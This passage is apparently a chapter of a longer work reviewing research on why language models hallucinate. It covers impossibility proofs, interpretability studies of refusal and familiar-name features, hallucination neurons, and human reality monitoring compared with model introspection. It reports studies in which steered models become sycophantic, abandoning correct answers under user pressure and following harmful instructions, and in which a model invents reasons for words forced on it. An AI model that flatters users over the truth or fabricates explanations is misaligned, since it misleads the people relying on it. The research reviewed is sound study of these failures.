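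Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) denies this, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they use "hallucinate" to mean different things.

The most sweeping claim comes from a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, who count any departure from the one correct answer as a hallucination. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), they show that every language model a computer can run hallucinates on some computable set of truths. The proof constructs a world in which the truth always differs from what the model outputs. The logic is sound, but because that world is constructed to make the model wrong, the proof implies little about how often a model will be wrong in the real one. Suzuki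 and colleagues later showed that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, even if it never reaches zero on an infinite set of questions.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) rejects the 2024 argument for why hallucination is inevitable but agrees that it is. He objects that the argument treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. He also points out that real prompts and responses have a limited length, so a model with enough resources could in theory memorise every correct response. He argues instead that hallucination is inevitable because the future need not resemble the past. In an example he borrows from Bertrand Russell, a turkey is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, but one day the farmer kills it. Xu does not count outdated facts as hallucination.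 He divides hallucination into false memory of something in the training data, which developers can correct, and false generalisation to new cases, which they can't rule out.

Bowen Xu argues that having a model abstain would defeat its purpose, because a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2 even if it has never seen the answer. He adds that a second model trained to catch errors would also have to generalise, and so would make errors of its own.

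Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, defines hallucination as more confidence than the model's internal components support, so even a true answer can count as a hallucination. He models those components as bidders in an auction for influence over the response. He proves that when they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can have four desirable properties at once: truthful reporting of the components' knowledge, no added unsupported confidence, participation by every relevant component, and the best available answer. All four are possible together when the components don't compete.

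In Karpowicz's example, a model knows that two countries held talks and that one wanted a trade agreement, but doesn't know the outcome. It could invent a 15% tariff cut, or report what it knows and admit that it doesn't know the rest. Karpowicz objects that the second answer may irritate users. But that answer contains no falsehood, so by the more usual definition the example shows that hallucination is avoidable.

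| Argument | What counts as hallucination | Does "I don't know" avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ziwei Xu and colleagues | Any output other than the one correct answer | No |
| Bowen Xu | False memory or false generalisation | Yes, but the model stops generalising |
| Karpowicz | Confidence beyond what the components support | Yes, but relevant knowledge may go unused |
| Kalai and colleagues | A plausible falsehood | Yes |

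Kalai and colleagues refute the claim that every possible model must state falsehoods. Their preprint describes a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know". But nobody would want this program as an assistant, and Bowen Xu says nobody should settle for such a system. The preprint also cites theoretical work showing that, for a wide range of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

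A model can avoid falsehoods by answering few enough questions, but one that answers new questions will sometimes be wrong. The better it can tell what it knows, the fewer useful answers it must give up to avoid errors. The four models' negative scores under the heavier penalties show that this ability still needed much improvement in early 2026.

### False training text, and mistakes that lead to more mistakes

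Real training text contains many errors, which the theorem doesn't account for. A model that has read a conspiracy theory often enough may repeat it, though post-training removes some of the common ones. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), false or outdated text teaches the model wrong associations between phrases. Even when the text is correct, a model that has learned that A is B may fail when asked about B. Unfamiliar wording also causes errors. In an example from the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier if it has rarely seen the question in that form.

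A model's earlier output can also lead it to state falsehoods. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so most of the false claims didn't come from a lack of knowledge. The model is continuing its own text, so after a wrong answer, an explanation that fits the answer becomes more likely than one that contradicts it.

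Those models are now old, but Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar effect in long answers from more recent open models. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim was more likely to follow another unsupported claim than a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the smallest tested for this, to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Part of this could be due to difficult topics, on which a model gets many things wrong in a row. Chakrabarti tried to allow for that by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

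His conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. On one set of questions, he estimates that the smallest Qwen3 model was wrong on 63% of its claims at the start of an answer and about 72% by the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The larger model's error rate grew much faster in relative terms, but the model was still far more accurate at the end of its answers than the smaller one was at the start.

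To test for cause and effect, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to monitor each word a weaker model chose. Where the two disagreed strongly, he made the weaker model less likely to choose words on which the disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35–74% across six models, though those figures are for the best setting tried on each model. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlation, but the stronger model also helped determine which words to suppress, so some of the reduction may have come from its greater knowledge.

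Mistakes that follow other mistakes are also harder to detect. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across repeated answers, for unsupported claims from four of the Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28–34% lower for claims that continued a run of fabrications than for the claim that began it, and the continuing claims were almost four times as common. After the first fabrication, the model's next words become easier to predict, so it shows less uncertainty where most of the false claims occur.

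## What happens inside a model when it answers instead of declining

Training can explain why models tend to guess, but not why the same model declines one question and invents an answer to another. To find out, researchers examine the numbers inside the network as it processes a question, then change some of them to see whether the response changes.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

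A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a list of numbers, its activations, and the parts of the layer add to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while neurons process what is already there. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each list contains 2,560 numbers. The final list for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

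A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as the name of a basketball player. They usually find features by training a second network to reconstruct the model's activations from a few patterns at a time. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it, so a label is an interpretation and may be wrong.

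A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether an answer will be false. One common score is how often the probe rates a wrong answer as more likely to be false than a right one (50% is chance). A good score shows that the activations contain information about the error, but not that they cause it.

To test for a cause, researchers intervene. They can multiply a neuron's activity by zero to switch it off, or by two to double it. For a feature, they add its pattern to the activations or subtract it:

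new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for neurons associated with invented references. The researchers suppress and amplify these neurons, then suppress the same number of randomly chosen neurons in five separate trials. The random trials matter because damaging any part of a network might change its answers.

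### A default refusal and features for familiar names

The best-known account of how a model comes to answer or decline is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models from 2024. They built an approximate copy of it in which 30 million features replaced the neurons, and traced which features contributed to a response. They then tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

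Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". When asked as a chatbot which sport Batkin plays, it declined. In the second case, features related to sport still promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to almost any chat question activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

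This arrangement can fail. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed the refusal even though the model had no correct title to give. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model declined to answer.

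Changing the known-answer features altered all four responses:

| Question | Usual response | Change to known-answer features | New response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Increase | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Decrease | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Increase | A fabricated answer |
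| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Wrong paper | Decrease | Declines |

These results are good evidence that the features affect the decision to answer, but the account is incomplete. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and increasing the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The Karpathy case is also ambiguous, because the model may have had the title of one of his papers in its parameters and failed to retrieve it.

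*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported similar features earlier, in the smaller Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features distinguished known from unknown names across all four categories. Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the feature for unknown names.

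In the 2-billion-parameter model, increasing the unknown-name feature made the chat version decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known player, while the corresponding change in Claude did not. Removing the feature's pattern from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Increasing the known-name feature had a much smaller effect overall, though it led the model to invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

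Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, before chat training. So the model seems to learn to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names in pretraining, and post-training then seems to connect that distinction to declining to answer. That fits the difference between Claude's two responses about Batkin.

The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some attention heads normally retrieve facts associated with a name, and increasing the feature made those heads attend less to the name. The feature can therefore make a model both more likely to decline and less able to find the answer.

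### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with hallucination in six open models. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was producing the answer itself, then trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on many neurons. The neurons it linked to wrong answers, the H-neurons, made up at most 0.035% of the total in any model. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of them among its 348,000 neurons.

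Classifiers using these neurons correctly labelled 70–84% of answers to new trivia questions, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked for most models on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". But for Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly labelled only 43% of answers to these questions, which is worse than guessing.

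When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models generally became more compliant. They were more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading information in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and carry out harmful instructions. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth. But none of these four tests measured false answers to ordinary factual questions, which the neurons were chosen to predict.

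The H-neurons seem to arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and chat training changed the H-neurons less than it did most other neurons. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that the pressure to state falsehoods begins in pretraining. But the neurons' activity could also reflect how obscure a subject is, since the classifiers were trained on questions that a model always or never gets right.

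Two later studies cast doubt on how general and how special these neurons are. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 78% of the time in the subject it was trained on, but only 56% of the time in another. However, some of the subjects were very different from factual recall, such as judging the mood of financial news and finding security flaws in software, where a wrong answer has little in common with an invented name.

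The other study used only factual questions and found better transfer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. In Gemma, a classifier trained on trivia ranked biomedical answers correctly 87% of the time and answers to web questions 72% of the time. The signal therefore seems to transfer between kinds of factual question, but not to every task a model can get wrong.

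Cavus and colleagues found less support for the idea that a few particular neurons are responsible. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had activity that closely tracked that of at least one unselected neuron. A classifier with a penalty for using many neurons will pick one member of such a group more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

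Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues regard this as confirmation of a causal effect, but the effect is small and reduces accuracy instead of improving it. Their scoring also counts refusals as wrong answers, so the model may have refused more often rather than made more mistakes.

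### An early push to answer and a late correction

In September 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined larger parts of the network: whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, they compared the most probable token that would begin an answer with the most probable token that would begin a refusal:

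$$\text{margin} = \ln\frac{p(\text{top answering token})}{p(\text{top declining token})}$$

A positive margin means that the token that begins an answer is more probable than the one that begins a refusal. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answer token about 26 times as probable. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or refuse.

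Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by giving each part of the model an adjustable valve. They trained the valves to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open them all and then to close them all. The parts that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose valves resisted this pressure. Parts that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than parts that promote declining, which often came too late to reverse the margin.

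Amplifying either group by a factor of up to three changed how often the models made each kind of mistake:

| | Declined an answerable question | Answered an unanswerable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplified answer-promoting parts | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplified decline-promoting parts | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The two error rates add up to almost the same total in every row. Amplification made the models more or less likely to answer, but no better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The equivalent in a listening experiment would be a listener who becomes more or less inclined to say "yes" with no change in sensitivity to the tone.

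The circuit contains information that the models don't use. A small classifier given the activity of the circuit's parts chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. A classifier given the activity of the same number of parts from elsewhere in the network was also right 69% of the time, so the improvement is specific to the circuit.

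The labels for the two groups are less secure. Removing the decline-promoting parts made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the answer-promoting parts. The second removal also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so the answer-promoting parts do more than push towards an answer. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the three chatbots' answers about PGGB.

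### Directions for declining

In November 2026, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa asked in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* whether models decline in the same way whatever the reason. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether there was a reason to decline. For example, "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" is about an invented book, while its partner is about *Pride and Prejudice*. Other pairs contrasted ambiguous questions with clear ones, and harmful requests with harmless ones. For each reason, they took the average activations on 64 questions that called for a refusal and subtracted the average on their 64 partners to get an "abstention direction".

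Adding one of these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B generally made it decline more, and subtracting it made it decline less. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. Itai and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B.

The directions for missing knowledge, ambiguity and harm overlapped only slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real. Weakening a model's safety refusals could therefore also make it fabricate more. For example, Qwen3-4B initially expressed uncertainty about who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, but after the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests,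 it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. The test questions were built the same way as the pairs that defined the directions, so the effects may be weaker on questions that people ordinarily ask.

### A wrong decision, a failed recall, or both

A model may also give a false answer because it can't retrieve a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

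GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but they failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without working through the question first. When models wrote out intermediate reasoning, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Models also did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they only had to choose from a list, which suggests that they had stored the facts.

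The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat. A fact counted as stored if it passed either of two tests, but it had to pass all four to count as known. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four, it would fail at least one for 34% of the facts. So "can't recall" here often means "doesn't recall reliably". Even so, many errors that look like missing knowledge are probably retrieval failures.

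Most hallucinations about facts happen when the model doesn't have the right fact or can't retrieve it, but answers anyway. Better retrieval would make some of these false answers true, while a better decision about whether to answer would replace them with "I don't know". Myths learned from the training text are an exception, because the model retrieves exactly what it learned.

The causal evidence is mostly about the decision:

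| Subject of the research | What interventions changed | What is only predictive or behavioural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features for known and unknown names | Refusals, fabrications and attention to the name | A separate "unknown" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found ranks errors correctly 73% of the time |
| H-neurons | Compliance with false premises and pressure from users | The link with wrong answers to factual questions |
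| Commit-abstain circuit | How readily models answer | The classifier's better choices |
| Abstention directions | How often models decline | How clearly the activations separate the two kinds of question |
| Failed recall | Recall, when models reason first | The inference that a fact is stored, which rests on answers and not on the network's activity |

Of the false answers examined here, the one about Karpathy most clearly links a spontaneous fabrication to an error in the decision to answer. Researchers don't yet know what share of everyday hallucinations begin that way.

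## Telling what one made up from what came from outside

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, use the example of a new couch to explain why people need reality monitoring, which is a way to tell perception from imagination. Someone who wants to know whether the couch will fit through the front door can imagine turning it on its side. The imagined couch has to behave like a real one, or the answer will be wrong, but the person mustn't end up believing that the couch is already indoors.

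Brain scans and recordings from single neurons show that people use their perceptual system to imagine things. Activity in that system is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that a couch is there or that the person is picturing one. A separate system for imagination would avoid this ambiguity, but it would need everything the perceptual system has learned about how objects look and move, so the brain would have to store it all twice. Copying only the scene of interest wouldn't be enough. Dijkstra and colleagues compare this to photographing the screen of a video game, which records the state of play but not how the game works out what happens next.

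The brain can't reliably tell what it imagined from what it perceived by the amount of detail, because imagination isn't limited to a rough spatial layout. Some imagining needs fine detail. After food poisoning, for example, it may help to avoid foods that look or taste much like the one responsible. People also picture details they don't need, such as the colour of a couch.

Another possible cue is control, since imagining something usually takes deliberate effort. But images also come to mind involuntarily, and people exert similar control over perception when they pay attention. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that detail and control each provide some evidence, and that the brain probably weighs them together and adjusts to the task, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex. This is a proposal for research more than a tested theory. If it is right, a hallucination could result from unusually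 vivid imagery, a missing sense of control, or a fault in how the brain weighs the two cues.

### Imagining stripes while looking for them

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed. One remarked, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real." Perky's result suggests that people mistake what they see for something imagined when it matches what they intend to imagine.

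Newer experiments show the opposite. In *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021), Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues had 96 people look for faint stripes in flickering visual noise, sometimes while imagining the same stripes. Imagining them raised false alarms by 11 percentage points and correct detections by 6. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether stripes would appear on 20% or 80% of trials. Imagining had a similar effect either way, so its effect seems separate from that of expectation. Imagining stripes with a different tilt did not have the same effect, which is evidence against a general bias towards answering "yes".

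Participants in such experiments know that real stripes may appear, which could change how they interpret what they see. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by testing each person only once. They asked 272 people online to imagine stripes while watching noise. On the last trial, real stripes gradually appeared without warning, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. The researchers then asked whether there had been real stripes on the screen or only imagined ones.

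When the real stripes matched the ones people were imagining, 41% of people judged them to be real, compared with 25% when the real stripes were at right angles to the imagined ones. If people kept imagination and perception separate, the tilt shouldn't have mattered, and if they discounted what they intended to imagine, matching stripes should have seemed real less often. Among people who saw matching stripes, those who judged them to be real also rated their own imagery as more vivid (an average of 3.1 compared with 2.2). They might have been rating the real stripes by mistake, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed no stripes. People who wrongly said there had been real stripes still reported more vivid imagery (2.8 compared with 2.3).

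Dijkstra and Fleming explain these results by supposing that the brain adds the two signals together and judges something to be real when

$$\text{perceived signal} + \text{imagined signal} > \text{reality threshold}$$

Suppose the threshold is 10, in arbitrary units. Faint stripes on the screen with a strength of 6 fall below it, as do imagined stripes with a strength of 5, but together they add up to 11 and seem real. Imagined stripes with a strength of 11 would seem real even with nothing on the screen. In this model, most people avoid hallucinating most of the time simply because imagery is usually weaker than perception.

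The 2025 brain-imaging study *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* looked for this combined signal while people searched for one pattern and imagined either the same pattern or a different one. Their judgements of reality varied with the combined strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain. Fluctuations in that activity also predicted when people would confuse what they imagined with what they saw. According to Scientific American, the region was more active when people reported seeing a pattern, whether or not it was there. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the result as higher brain regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus. The scans show only a correlation, so the activity may not cause the judgement.

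People might still sense that something is wrong when imagination misleads them. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this, with 102 and 111 participants, who rated their confidence after every trial. Someone who knew that imagining the stripes made them too ready to say "yes" should be less sure of each "yes" while imagining, and surer of each "no".

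The ratings showed no such pattern. In the second experiment, people were slightly surer of their "yes" answers while imagining the stripes they were looking for. The first experiment found no clear change in confidence. Statistical modelling showed no sign of insight in either experiment. The mistake was small in these experiments. In the second, the average scores correspond to a rise in false alarms from about 11% to 13%.

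Yet people did have some insight afterwards into how imagining the matching stripes had affected their answers, though they couldn't tell which answers it had affected. When the researchers asked them to rate the effect from 0 (much less likely to report stripes) to 100 (much more likely), the average response was 68. But their ratings were not significantly related to how much imagining the stripes had actually affected them.

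### Remembering where something came from

People also have to tell real events from imagined ones in memory. According to the source-monitoring framework of the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues, memories are not labelled with their source, so people have to infer it. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) lists the main clues as perceptual detail, context, and traces of mental effort. Someone who remembers a conversation along with the noise of the café will probably judge that it took place. If they mostly remember working out what to say, they may conclude that they only rehearsed it. Such inferences can go wrong when an imagined event was vivid and took little effort, or when a real one left few details.

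In a typical experiment, people read words and either see a matching picture or imagine one, and later say which they did for each word. Lavallé and colleagues pooled nine brain-imaging studies of such tasks, with 172 healthy people. They found activity in the front middle part of the prefrontal cortex and in the cerebellum, but few regions passed a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Better evidence comes from a study they cite in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex improved people's ability to tell what they had imagined from what they had perceived. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, reports that this area is less active during such tasks in people with schizophrenia and in healthy people with similar traits.

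### How the brain marks its own speech

The brain also uses its commands for deliberate actions to recognize the sensations they cause. When it sends a command to the muscles, it sends a copy, called the corollary discharge, to sensory areas, which use it to predict the resulting sensation and reduce their response. This helps explain why people can't tickle themselves. According to one theory, people hear voices when the corollary discharge fails to dampen the brain's response to their inner speech.

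*Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (Leptourgos and Corlett, 2020) reviews evidence for this theory. Patients have difficulty dampening the sensation of predictable touches, which fits the theory. So does a study of 28 schizophrenia patients, in which those with hallucinations and delusions more often mistook their own recorded speech for someone else's. These errors were related to the severity of their hallucinations.

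Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Leptourgos and Corlett say that the link between impaired speech signals and the severity of hallucinations is "by no means" consistent. And if the brain merely failed to mark its own actions, patients should mistake their own actions for someone else's, but they sometimes make the opposite mistake too. In an experiment with 30 people with schizophrenia, those with hallucinations or delusions of control were more likely to claim that another person's hand on a screen was their own.

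Leptourgos and Corlett suggest that both can happen in the same person. In their proposal, a failed corollary discharge leaves a sensation without an obvious cause, and the brain compensates by relying more on its expectations about what causes such sensations. The strong-prior account would then describe the second step of this process. The proposal explains the conflicting results, but they devised it for that purpose, so it needs new tests.

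The experiments with stripes also count against the idea that people always discount what they intend to imagine. But they don't refute the theory about voices, because picturing stripes doesn't require a command to move, while inner speech may involve the brain's system for producing speech.

### Does a language model know what it knows?

Gershman proposes that the brain contains a generator, which simulates sensory input, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the simulations from real input. He took the idea from generative adversarial networks, a type of AI, and calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative". A language model has something like a generator, but pretraining gives it no separate part for judging where its text came from. Any such ability would have to develop as a by-product of learning to predict text, or in post-training.

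The ability most relevant to invented facts is knowing whether one knows the answer, and language models have it to a useful degree. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly, though leading models still answered too readily when errors were heavily penalized.

A model can also judge whether it knows something without checking whether it has the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that respond to familiar names seem to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the associated facts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives this as an example of self-knowledge that need not involve introspection. The model may be predicting from the name in the question that it knows the answer, much as a person who recognises a name may assume they will remember the details.

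### From the prompt or from the parameters

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters respond when they answer a question with a document in the prompt and the user asks where the answer came from. In one case, the document said that the capital of France was Tokyo, and the instructions told the model to follow relevant documents even when they conflicted with its knowledge. The model answered "Tokyo" and attributed the answer to the document. When the document was about snow, the model answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to its own knowledge.

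The model might get this right by rereading the document and comparing it with the answer. To test this, the researchers used the model's cache, a store of numbers that it computes for each token and consults when processing later ones. The numbers for a word depend on the text before it, so two runs can contain the same question and answer but have different numbers stored for them. The researchers changed the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source:

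| Change to the cache | Source reports that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the document or replace it with another | 0% |
| Replace the numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had a different source | 100% |
| Replace them with those from a run that had the same source | 0% |

The results were the same for all four models. The models could quote a replacement document correctly, so they had access to it, but it didn't affect their reports of which source they had used. Those reports depended on a trace left from when they answered. In the two smaller models, changing a component of this trace during the answer also changed which source the model used in 51–85% of cases.

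This is a form of source monitoring, and it partly resembles how people infer a memory's origin from traces of how it formed. But the trace could mean that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. If the document says that the capital of France is Paris, the model attributes "Paris" to the document, although it would have given the same answer without the document. The percentages also cover only cases in which the model's original answer and report were as expected, and Afendulev and colleagues used only one wording of the question about the source.

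A model's report of where its answer came from is also hard to check from outside. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when the document and the model's memory agree, the text of the answer can't show which one it came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods for tracing an answer to its source were close to chance at telling the two apart. So researchers would have trouble confirming a model's report in these cases, even if it were accurate.

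### Recognising its own words

A model that reads a passage it wrote in an earlier conversation normally has no record of having written it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of model self-awareness, therefore calls recognising such text "amnesic authorship attribution", which depends on style instead of memory. Some studies found that models could pick out their own text, but *Know Thyself?* (2025), which asked ten models about texts each had written, concluded that they couldn't.

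Within a conversation, a model has more information for telling its own text from text that came from outside. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured how uncertain each model's next-token predictions were as it read all the answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was absent in the smallest models they tested and in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, so it seems to depend on both size and post-training. The result doesn't show that a model can report what it wrote.

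Lindsey tested such reports at Anthropic in October 2025. He gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the response to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey added the pattern of activity for "bread" before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its earlier internal state, not just with the sentence.

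Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar process in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, but wrote the start of its answer, "Haggis is", themselves. The model could often detect that someone else had supplied those words. When they replaced the stored numbers for the request with those from a request to describe haggis, the model stopped reporting this. The replacement worked even just before the model judged whether the words were its own, so it seems to make the comparison only when it needs to.

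These results resemble corollary discharge computationally, since both involve comparing what happened with what the system was about to do. The mechanisms are very different, however, and the model's comparison is much less dependable. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted answers that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's own preferences. The model detected only 9–35% of them, though it never objected to an answer it had really given.

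Models are also unreliable at noticing changes to their internal activity. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, it detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models wrongly reported one. In a separate test, models could copy out a sentence while naming an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected as they read the sentence. This suggests they can sometimes tell their input from something added to their internal activity.

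*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a critique, also from 2026, that challenges this interpretation. In the critique's experiments, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activity from a matching change to the input text. They may therefore be noticing that something is unusual without knowing whether it came from inside or outside, a distinction that reality monitoring requires. *Latent Introspection* itself found that some open models could detect injections, but the result depended heavily on the prompt. Giving Llama 70B a document with information about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75% to 38%.

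### Whether models lack self-monitoring

Barros holds that language models have no self-monitoring. De Boer and colleagues make the milder claim that models monitor themselves only weakly, which fits the evidence much better. Barros's claim is too strong for recent chat models. They can often tell which questions they are likely to get wrong, their reports about sources depend on how they produced the answer, and some can identify words they didn't generate. His claim fits base models better, since they did no better than chance at detecting injected concepts in Lindsey's tests. People also mistake imagination for perception, but seldom in ordinary waking life. The experiments with stripes used signals close to the limit of what people can see.

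Keeping better track of which words it wrote and where their content came from wouldn't stop a model from inventing most of the facts it makes up. When ChatGPT expanded PGGB as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", it could have correctly reported that it had written the words itself and that they came from its parameters, not from the prompt. The same report would have been true of the right answer, so it wouldn't have exposed the error. Knowing the source is more useful when a model summarises a document, because the model could then flag a detail that the document doesn't contain.

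If a model recognises its own words, its errors might even get worse. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising text makes a model's next predictions more certain, and a model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, whether or not the text is true. This could partly explain why models show less uncertainty once they have started to fabricate, although nobody has tested the connection directly.

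## Confabulation in patients and the case for using that word of models

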